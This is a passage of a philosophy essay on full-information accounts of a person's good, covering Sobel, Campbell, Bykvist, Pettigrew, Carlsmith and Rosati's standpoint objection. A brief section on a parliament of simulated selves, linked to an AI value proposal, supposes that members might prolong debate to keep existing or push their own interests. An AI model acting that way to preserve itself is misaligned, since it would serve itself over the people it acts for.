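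Nostalgia suggests that the loss is usually partial. A woman could hardly miss the excitement she felt about a song at fifteen if she had entirely forgotten it. Changes of sensibility make the advisor's memories less reliable, especially for lives very unlike the one she now identifies with, but they don't show that she would know nothing about what those lives were like.

### Whether the memories would drive her mad

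Sobel's other objection to the amnesia model is that the process might drive the advisor insane. A person who faces only twenty independent yes-or-no choices has 2²⁰ possible lives, or about a million. If each lasted seventy years, the advisor would recover more than seventy million years of memories, including every bereavement, addiction and prison sentence in those lives. Sobel also suggested that the advisor might come to think her actual self better off dead, which is a problem with her attitude to the person she advises.

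The obvious response is to require that the advisor be sane, a small addition to Railton's stipulation that she is free of cognitive error. But this might rule out every possible advisor, because she must also be similar enough to the actual self for her wishes to count, and perhaps anyone that similar would go mad.

No one has ever recovered a second lifetime of memories, let alone a million, so any prediction about the effect is a guess. The objection from recollection is stronger because it is based on something that happens to ordinary people when they change.

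### How accurate the advisor has to be

Some critics think the argument assumes an advisor who never makes a mistake. If she is allowed a few mistakes, each of the three models becomes usable. An advisor who relies on reports can estimate, and one who lives the lives in sequence can allow for having done some things before. One who has recovered from amnesia can misremember the village slightly and still be a much better judge than the actual woman, who has lived only part of one life.

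These critics add that a demand for perfect accuracy would rule out almost every moral theory. Suppose a bomb will destroy a city if a certain computer program ever stops running. Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Someone trying to bring about the best consequences could therefore face a question she had no method of answering. Few people would think this refutes utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being.

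Many comparisons between lives are unaffected by Sobel's argument, since nobody needs to live both lives to know that an untreated toothache makes a life worse.

But the comparison with utilitarianism works only for the epistemic use of the advisor. If the program stops, the city is destroyed whether or not anybody predicted it, so the utilitarian can say what the right answer was and how the person missed it. A theorist who defines a person's good by the advisor's wishes can't do this.

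Suppose one advisor remembers the village a little too fondly and another a little too coldly, and they want different lives for the woman. Unless the theorist accepts that the matter is indeterminate, as with the professor's two jobs, she needs a way to decide which errors are acceptable. The theorist can't decide this by checking which advisor gets closer to what is good for the woman.

### Campbell's rough comparisons

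Campbell developed a version of the amnesia model that tolerates some imprecision. His advisor can enter any life open to the actual self as often as she likes, with no memory of any other life while she is there. Afterwards she can recall how each moment felt at the time. She then ranks the lives by how satisfying they felt from the inside, and doesn't have to decide which one she wants for her actual self.

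She does this by comparing them in pairs. In each pair, a life gets two points if it was clearly more satisfying, none if it was clearly less satisfying, and one if she still can't tell after repeated visits and calls the two lives "roughly equal". She then ranks the lives by their total scores.

The scores are necessary because rough equality does not carry over from one pair to the next. She may be unable to separate X from Y, or Y from Z, and still be sure that X was more satisfying than Z. X then gets 1 + 2 = 3 points, Y gets 1 + 1 = 2 and Z gets 1 + 0 = 1, so the ranking is X, Y, Z. In general, if there are n lives, and a life has W clear wins and L clear losses, then

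score = (n − 1) + W − L.

This works well if the advisor never gets a clear comparison wrong and the smallest difference the advisor can detect is the same for every pair of lives. Under those conditions, a more satisfying life never scores lower than a less satisfying one.

The second condition may fail when the lives are very different. Suppose the advisor compares four city lives and one life in a convent, giving two points for a win and one for a tie. She can easily rank the city lives against each other, but the convent is so unlike them that she can't confidently place it above or below any of them, so she scores each of those comparisons as a tie. The convent gets four points, and the best city life gets seven, from three wins and a tie. The scores would be the same even if the convent were slightly more satisfying.

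Campbell would probably reply that two experiences are hard to compare only when they feel about equally good. He imagines someone who says that playing catch with her son and eating a good Thai meal can't be placed on one scale. We can make the meal gradually worse, with a hair in the dish, a rude waiter and too much spice, until she is sure that playing catch was more satisfying. This suggests that there is a single scale. But we may have to make the meal much worse before she is sure, so "roughly equal" can cover a wider range when the experiences are unlike each other, and that is enough to cause the problem with the convent.

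Campbell also argues that his advisor would be more reliable than people making comparisons we already trust. Someone who samples thirty-one flavours of ice cream can usually pick out her favourites, even though her mood, her hunger and the order of the flavours affect the result. By the end she may have forgotten the fifth flavour. She would do better if she could relive each tasting exactly as it happened, and the advisor can do this with entire lives.

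The actual self might become a philanthropist who delights in relieving suffering or a sadist who delights in causing it. Campbell, adapting a problem he finds in Rosati, concedes that no one can fully appreciate both delights at the same moment. He replies that no one can fully appreciate chocolate and strawberry at the same moment either, and we compare those without difficulty.

This is a good answer if the question is how much the person living each life enjoyed it. But a life of philanthropy may well change how a person judges cruelty, whereas tasting strawberry does not usually change her standards for judging chocolate. Campbell can set this difference aside because, on his view, nothing that happens afterwards can alter how satisfying a life felt, so if the advisor later decides that the sadist's pleasures were not satisfying at all, she has misremembered them.

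A full-information account needs the advisor to do more than rank lives by how satisfying they are. Campbell himself says that the most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, and that the advisor need not want that life for her actual self. She could therefore finish the ranking and still have to work out what she wants. If she then has to compare the philanthropist's life with the sadist's by some standard other than satisfaction, she must rely on her own values, which again raises the question of how living all those lives has affected them.

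### An ideal without human limits

Defenders of full-information accounts reply more generally that boredom, madness and unreliable memory are human weaknesses, which an ideal advisor doesn't need to have. They argue that we can reason about a mind that holds a million lives without strain, even if no human brain could, just as physicists reason about frictionless surfaces although there are none.

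Loeb worried about this kind of appeal because it relies on claims about what a person would want in conditions that break the laws of psychology. When we predict what a woman would do if she won the lottery, we change her bank balance and base the prediction on her existing character, memory and habits. If we also have to replace her memory and emotional responses, it is unclear what the prediction is based on, or whether it is still about her.

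One response is that the "laws" of psychology only describe how human brains happen to work, and that physics allows many other kinds of minds. This seems correct, and it answers the claim that a mind with such a large memory is strictly impossible.

A full-information account does not tell us which of these minds to consult. Velleman made this point about Brandt's theory, in a passage that Campbell quotes. People can't know everything, so a person who did would need a significantly different psychology, and many different changes might produce one. We could dull the woman's emotions so that a million bereavements don't overwhelm her. Or we could leave her emotions alone and separate her memories, so that she consults only one life at a time. Each change would give us an advisor who knows what all the lives were like, but the advisors might want different things for the woman in the village.

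The comparison with friction is of limited help here. A physicist can make a surface progressively smoother and watch the motion of a sliding block approach the ideal case, but nobody has a comparable test for preferences. We don't know whether a person's wants would settle as she remembered more lives, or whether they would settle in the same place however we had altered her mind to hold those memories.

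Campbell thinks his own version escapes this difficulty. In his view, any mind that can tell which of two experiences was more satisfying should produce the same ranking, however we idealized it, and he suggests that even a laboratory rat might do this by pressing levers. He may be right about satisfaction, but the advisor in a full-information account has to form a preference about how the actual self should live, and that preference could depend on how we altered the advisor's mind.

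## Combining or choosing among differently informed selves

If no single advisor can judge every life fairly, a full-information theorist could consult several, each with different information or from a different stage of the person's life. But the advisors may want different things for her, and the theorist would then have to work out her good from their separate wishes.

### Too many voices

Sobel's 1994 paper includes the "too many voices" objection, which would apply even if holding all the information were easy. A person's evaluative standpoint consists of the traits, capacities and concerns that shape which things she finds better than others, and it changes as she gets older. If we fully informed her at twenty and again at sixty, we might get two advisors who know the same facts and still disagree.

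Suppose that at twenty a woman wants above all to travel, and at sixty she wishes she had stayed near her sister. Suppose also that both selves are fully informed, so each knows exactly how lonely she would be abroad and how exciting the travel would be. The twenty-year-old still thinks the travel is worth it, and the sixty-year-old would still rather have had the years with her sister.

The theorist could favour the present self, since she is the one who has to decide. But the woman is twenty when she buys the ticket and sixty when she asks whether buying it was good for her, so the theory would give two answers about the same life. The theorist could instead favour the last self, who has seen how everything turned out. But a woman of ninety may no longer care about dancing, and that is a poor reason to think dancing did her no good at twenty. Favouring the wisest self would require a standard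 of wisdom that didn't come from one of the selves in dispute.

Sobel later defended a view that favours no particular moment. On this view, as Bramble explains in his review of Sobel's 2016 essay collection *From Valuing to Value*, a person's reasons at any time depend on the informed concerns of all her past, present and future selves. This seems to give her a reason to drive a fire engine because she wanted to as a child. Sobel therefore suggests counting only "now-for-now" desires, those a person has at a certain time about that same time. This restriction works well for dancing but helps less with the choice between travelling and staying near her sister, because the two selves disagree about how her whole life should go.

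Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, accepts that the selves would sometimes agree if each also knew how her wants were going to change. A bachelor who learns that he would not like being married once he was married may stop wanting to marry. But he would lose this desire only if it depended on his continuing to have it, and ideals are usually not like this. Someone who wants to be honest in ten years' time wants this even if he will have become dishonest and stopped caring by then. So two informed selves with different ideals can know all about each other and still disagree.

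### Comparing lives two at a time

Sobel himself has become less sure that a desire theory needs one mind to know what every life would be like. In a postscript to the 1994 paper, added for the 2016 collection, he suggests that comparing possible futures in pairs may be enough, and that not every option need be compared with every other. An advisor who compares a monk's life with a musician's has to know only what those two lives would be like.

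Bramble doubts, as Sobel did in 1994, that pairwise comparisons could produce a reasonably detailed ranking of the lives open to someone. Sobel had already mentioned the idea in a footnote to the original paper, and Bramble can't tell why Sobel now finds it more promising.

One reason for doubt is that the comparisons may be inconsistent with one another. Suppose a man could become a monk, a musician or a lawyer, and three informed versions of him rank these lives as follows.

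| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self A | monk | musician | lawyer |
| Self B | lawyer | monk | musician |
| Self C | musician | lawyer | monk |

If we settle each pair by majority, the monk's life beats the musician's, because selves A and B prefer it. The musician's life beats the lawyer's, because A and C prefer it. But the lawyer's life beats the monk's, because B and C prefer it. Each self's ranking is consistent, but the combined ranking is circular. Condorcet described the same paradox for elections in 1785.

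Comparing fewer pairs would hide the circle without removing it. If we first compare the monk with the musician and then the winner with the lawyer, the lawyer wins. If we start with the musician and the lawyer, the monk wins. The life left out of the first comparison always wins, although the order of comparison has nothing to do with the man's good.

We could give each life two points for every first place and one for every second place, but then all three lives get three points. Nobody knows whether informed selves would often disagree in this pattern. Versions of one person probably share many tastes, which should make circles less likely. Even if three good lives formed a circle, all of them could still beat a miserable one.

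The same problem can arise without any voting. A different advisor could compare each pair of lives, so that no advisor has to know more than two. The one who knows the monk and the musician may prefer the monk, the one who knows the musician and the lawyer may prefer the musician, and the one who knows the lawyer and the monk may prefer the lawyer. None has contradicted himself, since none has compared all three. A single advisor could notice the conflict and revise one of his preferences, but he would have to know all three lives.

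### Scoring a life by the wants within it

Sobel's other suggestion is to score each life separately before comparing lives. The extent to which a person's wants are satisfied within a life, expressed as a figure such as "74 percent satisfied", would measure how much that life benefits her. He calls theories of this kind "isolatable". They make the amnesia model unnecessary, since nobody has to remember one life while judging another.

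Suppose the woman choosing between her isolated village and journalism would satisfy nine of her ten wants in the village and fourteen of her twenty wants as a journalist. If all the wants are equally strong, the village scores 90 percent and journalism 70 percent. By this measure, the village is better for her, even though she would get five more things she wants as a journalist. As a journalist, she could also raise her score to 100 percent without gaining anything, by ceasing to want the six things she can't have. A man who wanted only to count blades of grass, and could do it, would also score 100 percent.

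If we count satisfied wants instead of taking a percentage, journalism wins by fourteen to nine, but this method rewards having many wants. Bykvist points out that if every satisfied want made life better, a person could benefit herself by creating wants not to have a headache and then satisfying them. He would count only things she feels positively about, and most people feel neutral about not having a headache. This excludes the headache wants, but it still counts the hundreds of small, positive wants for particular stamps that someone acquires by taking up stamp collecting.

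Subtracting the frustrated wants from the satisfied ones gives 9 − 1 = 8 for the village and 14 − 6 = 8 for journalism, which is a tie. So three simple formulas give three different verdicts on the same two lives, and we can't work out which formula to use just from the idea that a person's good depends on her wants. Weighting each want by its strength would help, since the journalist's six frustrated wants might be trivial. But the percentage would still be higher for a person who had one strong want and satisfied it than for a person who had many and satisfied most but not all of them.

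Bramble raises a different problem. If a person knows as little as the villager does about the other lives she might have led, how could her preferences about her actual life be well informed enough to carry authority?

Sobel has a possible answer, because he thinks what matters is whether a desire responds to its object as it really is. The villager knows what her evenings are like, so she isn't mistaken about them when she likes them. This seems right for desires that concern only things she knows firsthand. But she may also want to make good use of her talents, and she can't tell how far she has succeeded without knowing what else she could have done with them.

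### Letting each self judge only its own life

Bykvist also wants each life judged from the perspective of the person living it, but he asks about her attitude to her life as a whole instead of counting her wants. He imagines a philosopher who must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and a career as a folk fiddler in Sweden. The philosopher will come to prefer whichever life he chooses.

Suppose we defer to whichever self becomes actual. Then Oxford is better for him if he goes there, and Sweden is better if he goes there. He would have to know what he was going to do before he could find out which choice was better, and Bykvist, like Baker, thinks this would leave him nothing to deliberate about. We could avoid this by always using the preferences he has in the actual world, but those preferences would then determine how well off he was even in a life that had completely changed his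 character.

Bykvist's solution is to consult every possible self, but only about the life that self would lead. If a person could become a philosopher in Oxford or a fiddler in Sweden, we compare how much the philosopher would favour his life with how much the fiddler would favour his. The better life is the one favoured more by the self who would lead it. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) had already argued that what a person prudentially ought to do does not depend on how he would have felt about a life if he had never led it.

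This can overrule a preference on which both selves agree. Suppose a woman's attitudes to staying single and marrying follow one of Bykvist's numerical cases. Positive numbers mean she favours a life, negative numbers mean she disfavours it, and zero means she is indifferent.

| | Her attitude to the single life | Her attitude to the married life |
|---|---|---|
| If she stays single | 0 | −2 |
| If she marries | 8 | 6 |

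She will prefer the single life whether or not she marries. But she will be indifferent to her life if she stays single and favour it if she marries, so Bykvist concludes that marrying is better for her. One might object that she would regret marrying, but he answers that the 6 is her attitude to her married life as a whole, including any regret.

Some readers will find this hard to accept, but the principle Bykvist gives up can lead to a circular ranking. On that principle, one life is better for someone than another if they would prefer it whichever of the two they led. Suppose the man would have Self A's ranking if he became a musician, B's if he became a monk and C's if he became a lawyer. For each pair of lives, the two selves who would lead them agree about which is better, but the three results form a circle. Bykvist uses a case with this structure against the principle.

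His own view requires us to compare how strongly different selves favour their lives. He replies that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He also suggests measuring how much a self favours its life by how strongly it prefers that life to something that leaves it indifferent. This gives us a way to measure the strength of each self's preferences, but we still have to say when a preference of the fiddler's is as strong as one of the philosopher's.

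A more serious worry is that living a certain life can make a person enthusiastic about it. A heroin addict may favour a life with heroin more intensely than a teacher favours teaching, but few people would treat this as a reason to start taking heroin. Bykvist assumes that only rational and suitably informed attitudes count, which may exclude the addict's. It is less clear that this would exclude the attitude of a devoted member of a strict sect who has learned every relevant fact and still loves his life. If his attitude counts, life in the sect may be best for many people who would now be horrified by it.

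### Averaging the selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew proposes that someone whose values might change with a decision should treat himself as a "corporate entity", a collection of selves with different values, and choose on behalf of all of them. He had spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that his present values might favour remaining child-free while his values as a parent might favour adoption.

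Pettigrew does this with a weighted average. If self i assigns utility uᵢ(x) to an outcome x, and wᵢ is the weight that self receives, then the value of x to the whole person is

U(x) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(x), where the weights add up to 1.

An average can break the circle because it reflects how strong the preferences are. Suppose the three informed selves assign these utilities, which fit their earlier rankings.

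| | Monk | Musician | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self A | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Self B | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Self C | 0 | 10 | 6 |

With equal weights, the monk's life averages about 4.7, the musician's 6 and the lawyer's about 5.3, so the musician's life is best. But if Self B gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, the lawyer's life becomes best at 6.5, and the other two fall to 4.5. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, and Pettigrew devotes the second half of his book to how to set them. He asks, among other things, how much past selves should count and whether nearer selves should count for more than distant ones.

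The result also depends on how we put the selves on a common scale. Doubling all of Self B's numbers would represent the same preferences, just as switching from metres to feet does not make a table longer. But with equal weights, doubling them would give the lawyer's life the highest average, about 8.7 against 6 for each of the others. So averaging, like Bykvist's view, requires comparing the strength of different selves' preferences.

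Pettigrew's weights are easier to defend because he is giving a theory of rational choice. Someone deciding whether to adopt can reasonably care more about the selves closest to him. It is much less natural to say that adoption does him more good because he has decided to give those selves more weight. A theorist who used Pettigrew's average to define a person's good would need to justify the weights without appealing to what is good for that person.

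### Leaving some lives unranked

A more cautious theorist can decline to combine the selves where they disagree. On this view, one life is better for a person than another only if all her informed selves prefer it. Otherwise the two lives are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

This gives no ranking for the monk, the musician and the lawyer, since the three selves don't agree about any pair. That may be the right answer. It is more accurate to call the lives incomparable than equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly better violin should make the musician's life the best of the three, but the violin need not change any self's ranking. A theory of well-being also doesn't need to be more precise than well-being itself, just as a good definition of a heap shouldn't specify an exact number of grains.

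The selves will still agree about many things. In his 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith expects that few of his possible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible. So devoting his life to eating bricks would be a mistake, even if those selves couldn't agree on what he should do instead.

How many lives this view can rank depends on which selves we consult. Adding a self can never increase agreement, and a single self who likes bricks would be enough to make the brick-eater's life incomparable with an ordinary one. The theorist could ignore such selves, but she would have to explain what was wrong with a self who was fully informed and consistent. Even unanimity would not justify a ranking if Bykvist is right about the woman who would prefer the single life whatever she did.

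### A parliament of one person's selves

Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI, raises a similar problem of combining selves, and one suggested solution is a parliament. We would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would get seats in the parliament, where they would vote on what she should do and trade with each other.

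Trading can achieve some of what averaging does. Suppose one member cares a lot about the person's career and little about where she lives, while another has the opposite priorities. If they agree to support each other, both get what matters most to them without measuring their preferences on a common scale. But trades are harder to find when the question is whether to be a monk or a lawyer, because whoever loses that vote may have little left to bargain for.

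A parliament can deal with the problem of too many voices because it has a procedure for combining several opinions into one decision. It also avoids the objections to the amnesia model, since no member has to remember many lives. But this also means that no member has lived all the lives being compared. If the experience requirement is true, the monk votes on the lawyer's life knowing only what the lawyer tells him, and he may be as wrong about that life as the lawyer is about the monastery.

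Someone also has to choose the members of the parliament. If most of the person's possible lives would drive her insane, most members chosen at random would be insane. We could admit only sane members, or only those who had developed in a healthy way, but then we would have to judge which changes are healthy. Including every possible version would not avoid the problem, because the result would still depend on how many similar versions we counted separately.

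The members might also have interests of their own. A simulated self might prolong the debate to keep existing, or might argue for whichever life would make the actual person most like him. If the simulations were detailed enough to be conscious, the people running them could have duties to the members. A parliament of selves who had all enjoyed extraordinary lives might still decide that the actual person would be better off dead.

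The result also depends on the voting rules, as the circle of three lives showed. Carlsmith doubts that any set of rules is best independently of somebody's values. If we choose the rules by the person's own values, she may be as torn about the rules as she is about her career. If we use her idealized values instead, we first need to know how to idealize her, and many procedures would produce a self who approves of the procedure, as brainwashing might well do.

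These defects are tolerable if the parliament's decision is only evidence of what is good for her, but not if the decision defines her good, because her good would then change with the choice of members or rules.

### Letting the actual self choose

On a more recent view, the actual self makes the final decision. The man considers every ideal version of himself, including the monk, the musician and the lawyer, and chooses the one he would want to be. He should then do what that self would want him to do. Like a trustee, the chosen self can decide what is in his interests rather than simply carry out his present wishes.

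This has some basis in how people already make decisions. They choose role models and turn down jobs because they would dislike the person they would have to become. The view also keeps the man's good connected to what moves him, as internalism about a person's good requires. A parliament's verdict might not move him, especially if the members had reached it through a complicated trade and for conflicting reasons.

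The theorist could instead give authority to the ideal self who most resembles the actual man. But resemblance might mean keeping as many of his wants as possible or only his strongest ones, and these tests may pick out different selves. It is also unclear why resemblance should matter so much, since if the man has been badly wrong about his life, the self who has learned the most from the facts may be quite unlike him.

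It may seem odd to ask an ignorant man which informed self to trust, since his ignorance was the reason for consulting informed selves. Defenders reply that his ignorance has already been dealt with, because every self he can choose from is fully informed and rational. On their view, this rules out lives based on mistakes and leaves him free to choose among the rest.

But he still has to know something about the candidates. If he has only a short description of each, he may choose the musician because he imagines the applause and forgets about the practice, which is the kind of error that full information was supposed to correct. If he fully understands what each candidate knows, including what it was like to live each life, then he holds all the lives in one mind, and the view needs the advisor whom Sobel argued we can't have.

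Partial knowledge may be enough. The man could learn what each ideal self recommends and how the recommendations fit into a life, and he could have the silver or bronze knowledge that Cath describes. But there are many ways to give him partial knowledge, and he might choose the monk after one account of the candidates and the lawyer after another. Defenders of the view accept that their solution fails if there is no determinate answer about whom he would choose. The man making this choice is also hypothetical, because no actual person has ever surveyed all his ideal selves.

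Carlsmith avoids that last difficulty by leaving the choice to the person as he actually is. His essay is about what is valuable relative to a person, which is broader than well-being, but the same question arises. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with incomprehensible machinery and insists that preferring happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith treats his possible selves as advisors he can heed or ignore, and thinks he can decide how far to trust this one. He would share its values if he became it, but he doesn't think this obliges him to share them now.

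On this view, a person sometimes creates their values by choosing, instead of discovering them. No correct answer exists before such a choice, so the person doesn't need the missing information to choose correctly. Carlsmith admits he hasn't worked out how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one, though he is moderately optimistic that it does.

He still allows that people can be mistaken about how to get what they already value, so Lonnie can be wrong to drink milk when he wants to feel better. But suppose the man enters the monastery because he has chosen to value that life, and years later wishes he had become a musician. If his first choice set the standard for judging his life, he can say that he has since chosen a different standard, but not that he was wrong about which life was good for him.

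## Whether a fully informed advisor keeps the person's standpoint

Sobel's argument is about how much experience one mind can hold. Rosati raised a different problem, which would remain even if the advisor had a perfect memory and no risk of going mad. To appreciate every life open to a person, the advisor would need incompatible traits. Rosati concluded that an advisor who somehow had them all would have no standpoint from which to prefer one life to another.

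### Ice cream and sympathy

In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) explains the argument by contrasting two choices. When a person chooses between licorice and peach ice cream, her tastes stay the same whichever flavour she eats, so she can judge both with the same palate. But if she is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness", she is deciding whether to cultivate or stifle certain sensibilities, and so what she will later be able to appreciate.

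Suppose Ruth, who is twenty, could become either sympathetic or obtuse. If she becomes sympathetic, she will notice when a colleague goes quiet at lunch and be glad she asked what was wrong, whereas an obtuse Ruth will finish her lunch and get back to work without feeling that she has missed anything. The obtuse life is attractive because other people's moods would never spoil her weekends, though it is easy partly because she doesn't notice what she is ignoring. A sympathetic advisor who tried this life would notice the colleague at once, while an obtuse advisor who tried the sympathetic life would find other people's problems exhausting.

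According to Norlin, the argument starts from the claim that a normal person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already the right sort of person. To appreciate both, the advisor would have to be "chameleon-like", changing into whatever sort of person each life required. But she needs some settled concerns to prefer one life to another, and she would have none. She would presumably favour whichever trait she had at the time, sympathy or obtuseness.

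Shemmer gives a shorter version of the objection, in which the advisor would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time. He thinks this is impossible, because experiencing an event from one point of view excludes experiencing it from a conflicting one. This version is easier to answer, since the advisor could occupy the points of view in turn, as Campbell's advisor does by visiting one life after another. The chameleon version already allows for that. Its objection is that the advisor is no longer anyone in particular when the lives have to be compared.

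Both versions depend on what it means to appreciate a life. It could mean knowing what the life is like for the person living it. A man who has left a religious order may know exactly what morning prayers were like for him, although they no longer move him. If such knowledge is enough, one advisor could perhaps appreciate both of Ruth's possible lives.

Appreciating a life could also mean finding it good in the way that the person living it does. The two lives then seem to require incompatible traits, because nobody can be contentedly unaware of a colleague's distress and also glad to have noticed it. But a full-information account may not need this stronger kind of appreciation. Its defenders wanted an advisor who makes no mistakes about the options, and she can understand obtuseness correctly without finding it good. Rosati's supporters can cite Sidgwick, who asked for a forecast that was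 emotional as well as intellectual. An advisor who knows that the prayers were moving but feels nothing herself has arguably met only the intellectual requirement.

### Three possible advisors

If appreciating a life requires the traits that go with it, the theorist has to choose between three unsatisfactory advisors. Suppose Ruth has already become rather obtuse and often tells her friends about their faults. Norlin gives this kind of behaviour as an example of something an advisor can understand only by empathising with the friends.

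An advisor who kept Ruth's traits could know every fact about how the friends react, including that one of them cries in the car afterwards. But she would be no better than Ruth at feeling how much this hurts, and would probably underrate the sympathetic life. An advisor who acquired empathy would understand the friends and probably want Ruth to stop. Ruth could object that she is not the kinder woman who would want this. An advisor with all the traits would feel the friends' discomfort but share Ruth's indifference to it, so she might have no view about what Ruth should do.

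The advisor who keeps Ruth's traits is sometimes an acceptable choice. Cath's ambulance officer knows something about war without having fought in one. Similarly, an obtuse advisor could use whatever discomfort she has felt to estimate what the friends feel. Her estimate may be good enough if the advisor's wishes are only evidence of what is good for Ruth, but not if they define it.

An advisor can also gain new traits and still speak for the person she advises. Lonnie-Plus has powers of thought that Lonnie lacks, but he uses them to serve concerns that they share. The difficulty arises when a new capacity brings a new concern. A skilled con man can read other people's feelings without being moved by them, so perhaps the advisor could learn how the friends feel without starting to care. But much of what is rewarding about the sympathetic life comes from caring, so she would miss it.

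Shemmer describes a clearer case of a new concern. A man's fully informed self converts to a religion, which his information permits but does not require, and then wants the actual man to convert too. Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable for the man to convert, even if he learned that his informed self wanted him to. Nothing the informed self has discovered makes the conversion a correction of the man's earlier view. Ruth's case is harder to classify, because an advisor may come to care about the friends' discomfort by learning how bad it is.

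The claim that an advisor with every trait would have no view is also open to doubt. People with conflicting traits often make decisions. A shy but curious man may go to a party because his curiosity is stronger, and an advisor with conflicting traits might decide in the same way. But her decision would depend on how strong each trait was, and the theorist would have to set those strengths. If each trait were as strong in the advisor as it is in Ruth, the advisor would again underrate sympathy, because Ruth has so little of it. The theorist could instead make all the traits equally strong, but would need a reason for doing so, just as for choosing the weights in Pettigrew's average.

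### The same individual and the same standpoint

Critics who say that a changed advisor would speak for "someone else" could mean that she is a different individual from Ruth, as Ruth's sister is, or that she is the same individual with a different evaluative standpoint.

Sobel's "too many voices" objection relies on the fact that a person's standpoint can change as she gets older. Different people can also share a standpoint, as close friends with the same tastes and ideals nearly do.

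Rosati's argument depends on whether Ruth and her advisor share a standpoint, not on whether they are the same individual. Even if they were the same individual, perhaps because the advisor had Ruth's brain and all her memories, the advisor might still judge Ruth's options by concerns that Ruth does not share. Showing that they were different individuals would not establish the objection either. A well-informed stranger who had exactly Ruth's concerns and was trying to help her might give her more suitable advice than a self who had been through a conversion.

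Rosati seems to have accepted this. Shemmer reports that she did not think the fully informed self had to be the same person as the actual self in the ordinary sense. She thought it was enough if the informed standpoint addressed the concerns that had led the person to look for a better vantage point. Suppose Ruth has lost two friends and starts to wonder about her life and what went wrong. An advisor with far more empathy than Ruth could address that concern, but an advisor who no longer saw any point in friendship could not, even if she remembered Ruth's whole life.

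Standpoints can also differ by degrees, even if, as some philosophers have held, identity cannot and a person either is Ruth or is not. A theorist who relies on sameness of standpoint therefore has to say how much change is too much and which changes matter most.

### Which changes people think alter a person

*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online studies with American participants on a related question: which mental changes people think make someone a different person.

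In one study, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who needs a partial brain transplant after a car accident in 2049. Each participant read one of five versions, which differed only in what Jim had lost after the operation, and then rated the statement that the patient was still Jim from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement), with 4 as neutral.

The average rating was 2.3 when Jim had lost nothing, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, and 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or all his desires. It was 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience, the only version in which participants leaned on average towards saying that he was no longer Jim.

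In another study, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently removed a single trait. They rated how much each pill would change a person, from 0 percent (the same person) to 100 percent (completely different). Another 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated, also from 0 to 100 percent, how much each change in him altered his "true self".

| Type of trait | Average change from a pill (%) | Average change in an old friend (%) |
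|---|---|---|
| Morality | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Personality | 51.8 | 45.3 |
| Basic cognition | not a category | 38.1 |
| Memory | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4 | 31.1 |
| Perception | 37.7 | 29.7 |

The remaining studies used supernatural stories. In one, 318 people rated which of a man's traits would follow his soul into a new body. Moral traits averaged 4.73 out of 7, memories 4.21 and bodily traits 2.19. In another, 118 people chose which trait in a pair was more likely to survive reincarnation. They picked honesty in 89 percent of the trials in which it appeared. They picked even wholesomeness, the least popular moral trait, more often than any personality trait, such as creativity or a sense of humour. Belief in souls or reincarnation made no significant difference to these patterns.

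Some of the ratings for single traits closely match the contrast between ice cream and sympathy. On average, participants thought a pill that removed someone's enjoyment of a favourite food would change her by 28.4 percent, while one that removed her empathy for suffering would change her by 64.3 percent. A pill that stopped her "being a jerk" scored 64.0. So participants seem to have thought that moving between something like Ruth's two lives, in either direction, would change a person a great deal.

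An ideal advisor would gain traits as well as lose them, and the study of the old friend covered gains. Participants thought that becoming empathetic would change the friend's true self by 57.7 percent, and becoming better at planning ahead by 39.2 percent. This suggests that people would more readily recognise themselves in an advisor who had only become cleverer than in one who had become kinder.

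All these figures measure judgments about identity. They do not show what identity consists in, let alone whose wishes determine what is good for a person, and Strohminger and Nichols say their aim is descriptive. The general pattern does seem reliable. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the work in *The essential moral self*, by Feldman and Wong in 2025, and records it as successful.

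But the judgments also depend on who makes them. The research summary *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people who scored higher on a measure of psychopathy gave moral traits less extra weight, or none. Perhaps an obtuse person would see less difference between herself and a kinder advisor than her friends would.

The participants may have been judging how much of someone's character had changed, rather than whether he was still the same individual. A rating of about 60 percent makes more sense as a judgment about character, which is closer to a judgment about his standpoint. If a friend borrowed money and then turned cruel, few people would conclude that the borrower no longer existed and the debt was void.

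Participants also judged other people, whereas Ruth has to decide whether an advisor speaks for her. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that memories and preferences may matter more to how we see ourselves than to how others see us. If so, Ruth might mind losing her memories or having her tastes change more than these averages indicate.

### Keeping a standpoint while learning about others

Many people have appreciated more than one standpoint. A man who was insensitive until his first child was born may remember how simple his evenings used to be and still understand what he liked about them. Changes of sensibility can distort such memories, but he can appreciate something of both lives without perfect recall. An advisor could perhaps do the same with many more standpoints.

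This is a fair reply to the claim that nobody could appreciate both lives, but it doesn't show how the advisor would choose between them. The father prefers his present life because he is now a sympathetic man who remembers having been obtuse. If he had changed in the opposite direction, he might remember just as much and prefer being obtuse. He remembers both standpoints but compares them from the one he has now. An advisor who relied on memory would do the same, so we would still have to ask whether her present standpoint was close enough to Ruth's.

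In his thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) defends the changed advisor more directly, arguing that the changes to a person's motives would be beneficial. Rosati had worried that becoming fully informed might change someone's personality so much that nobody could rule out new repugnant traits. If Beaulieu is right, an advisor who gains empathy might be an improved Ruth instead of a stranger.

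But "beneficial" can't mean "good for Ruth" without making the account circular, and it can't just mean that the advisor is glad to have changed, since brainwashing might also make someone glad to have changed.

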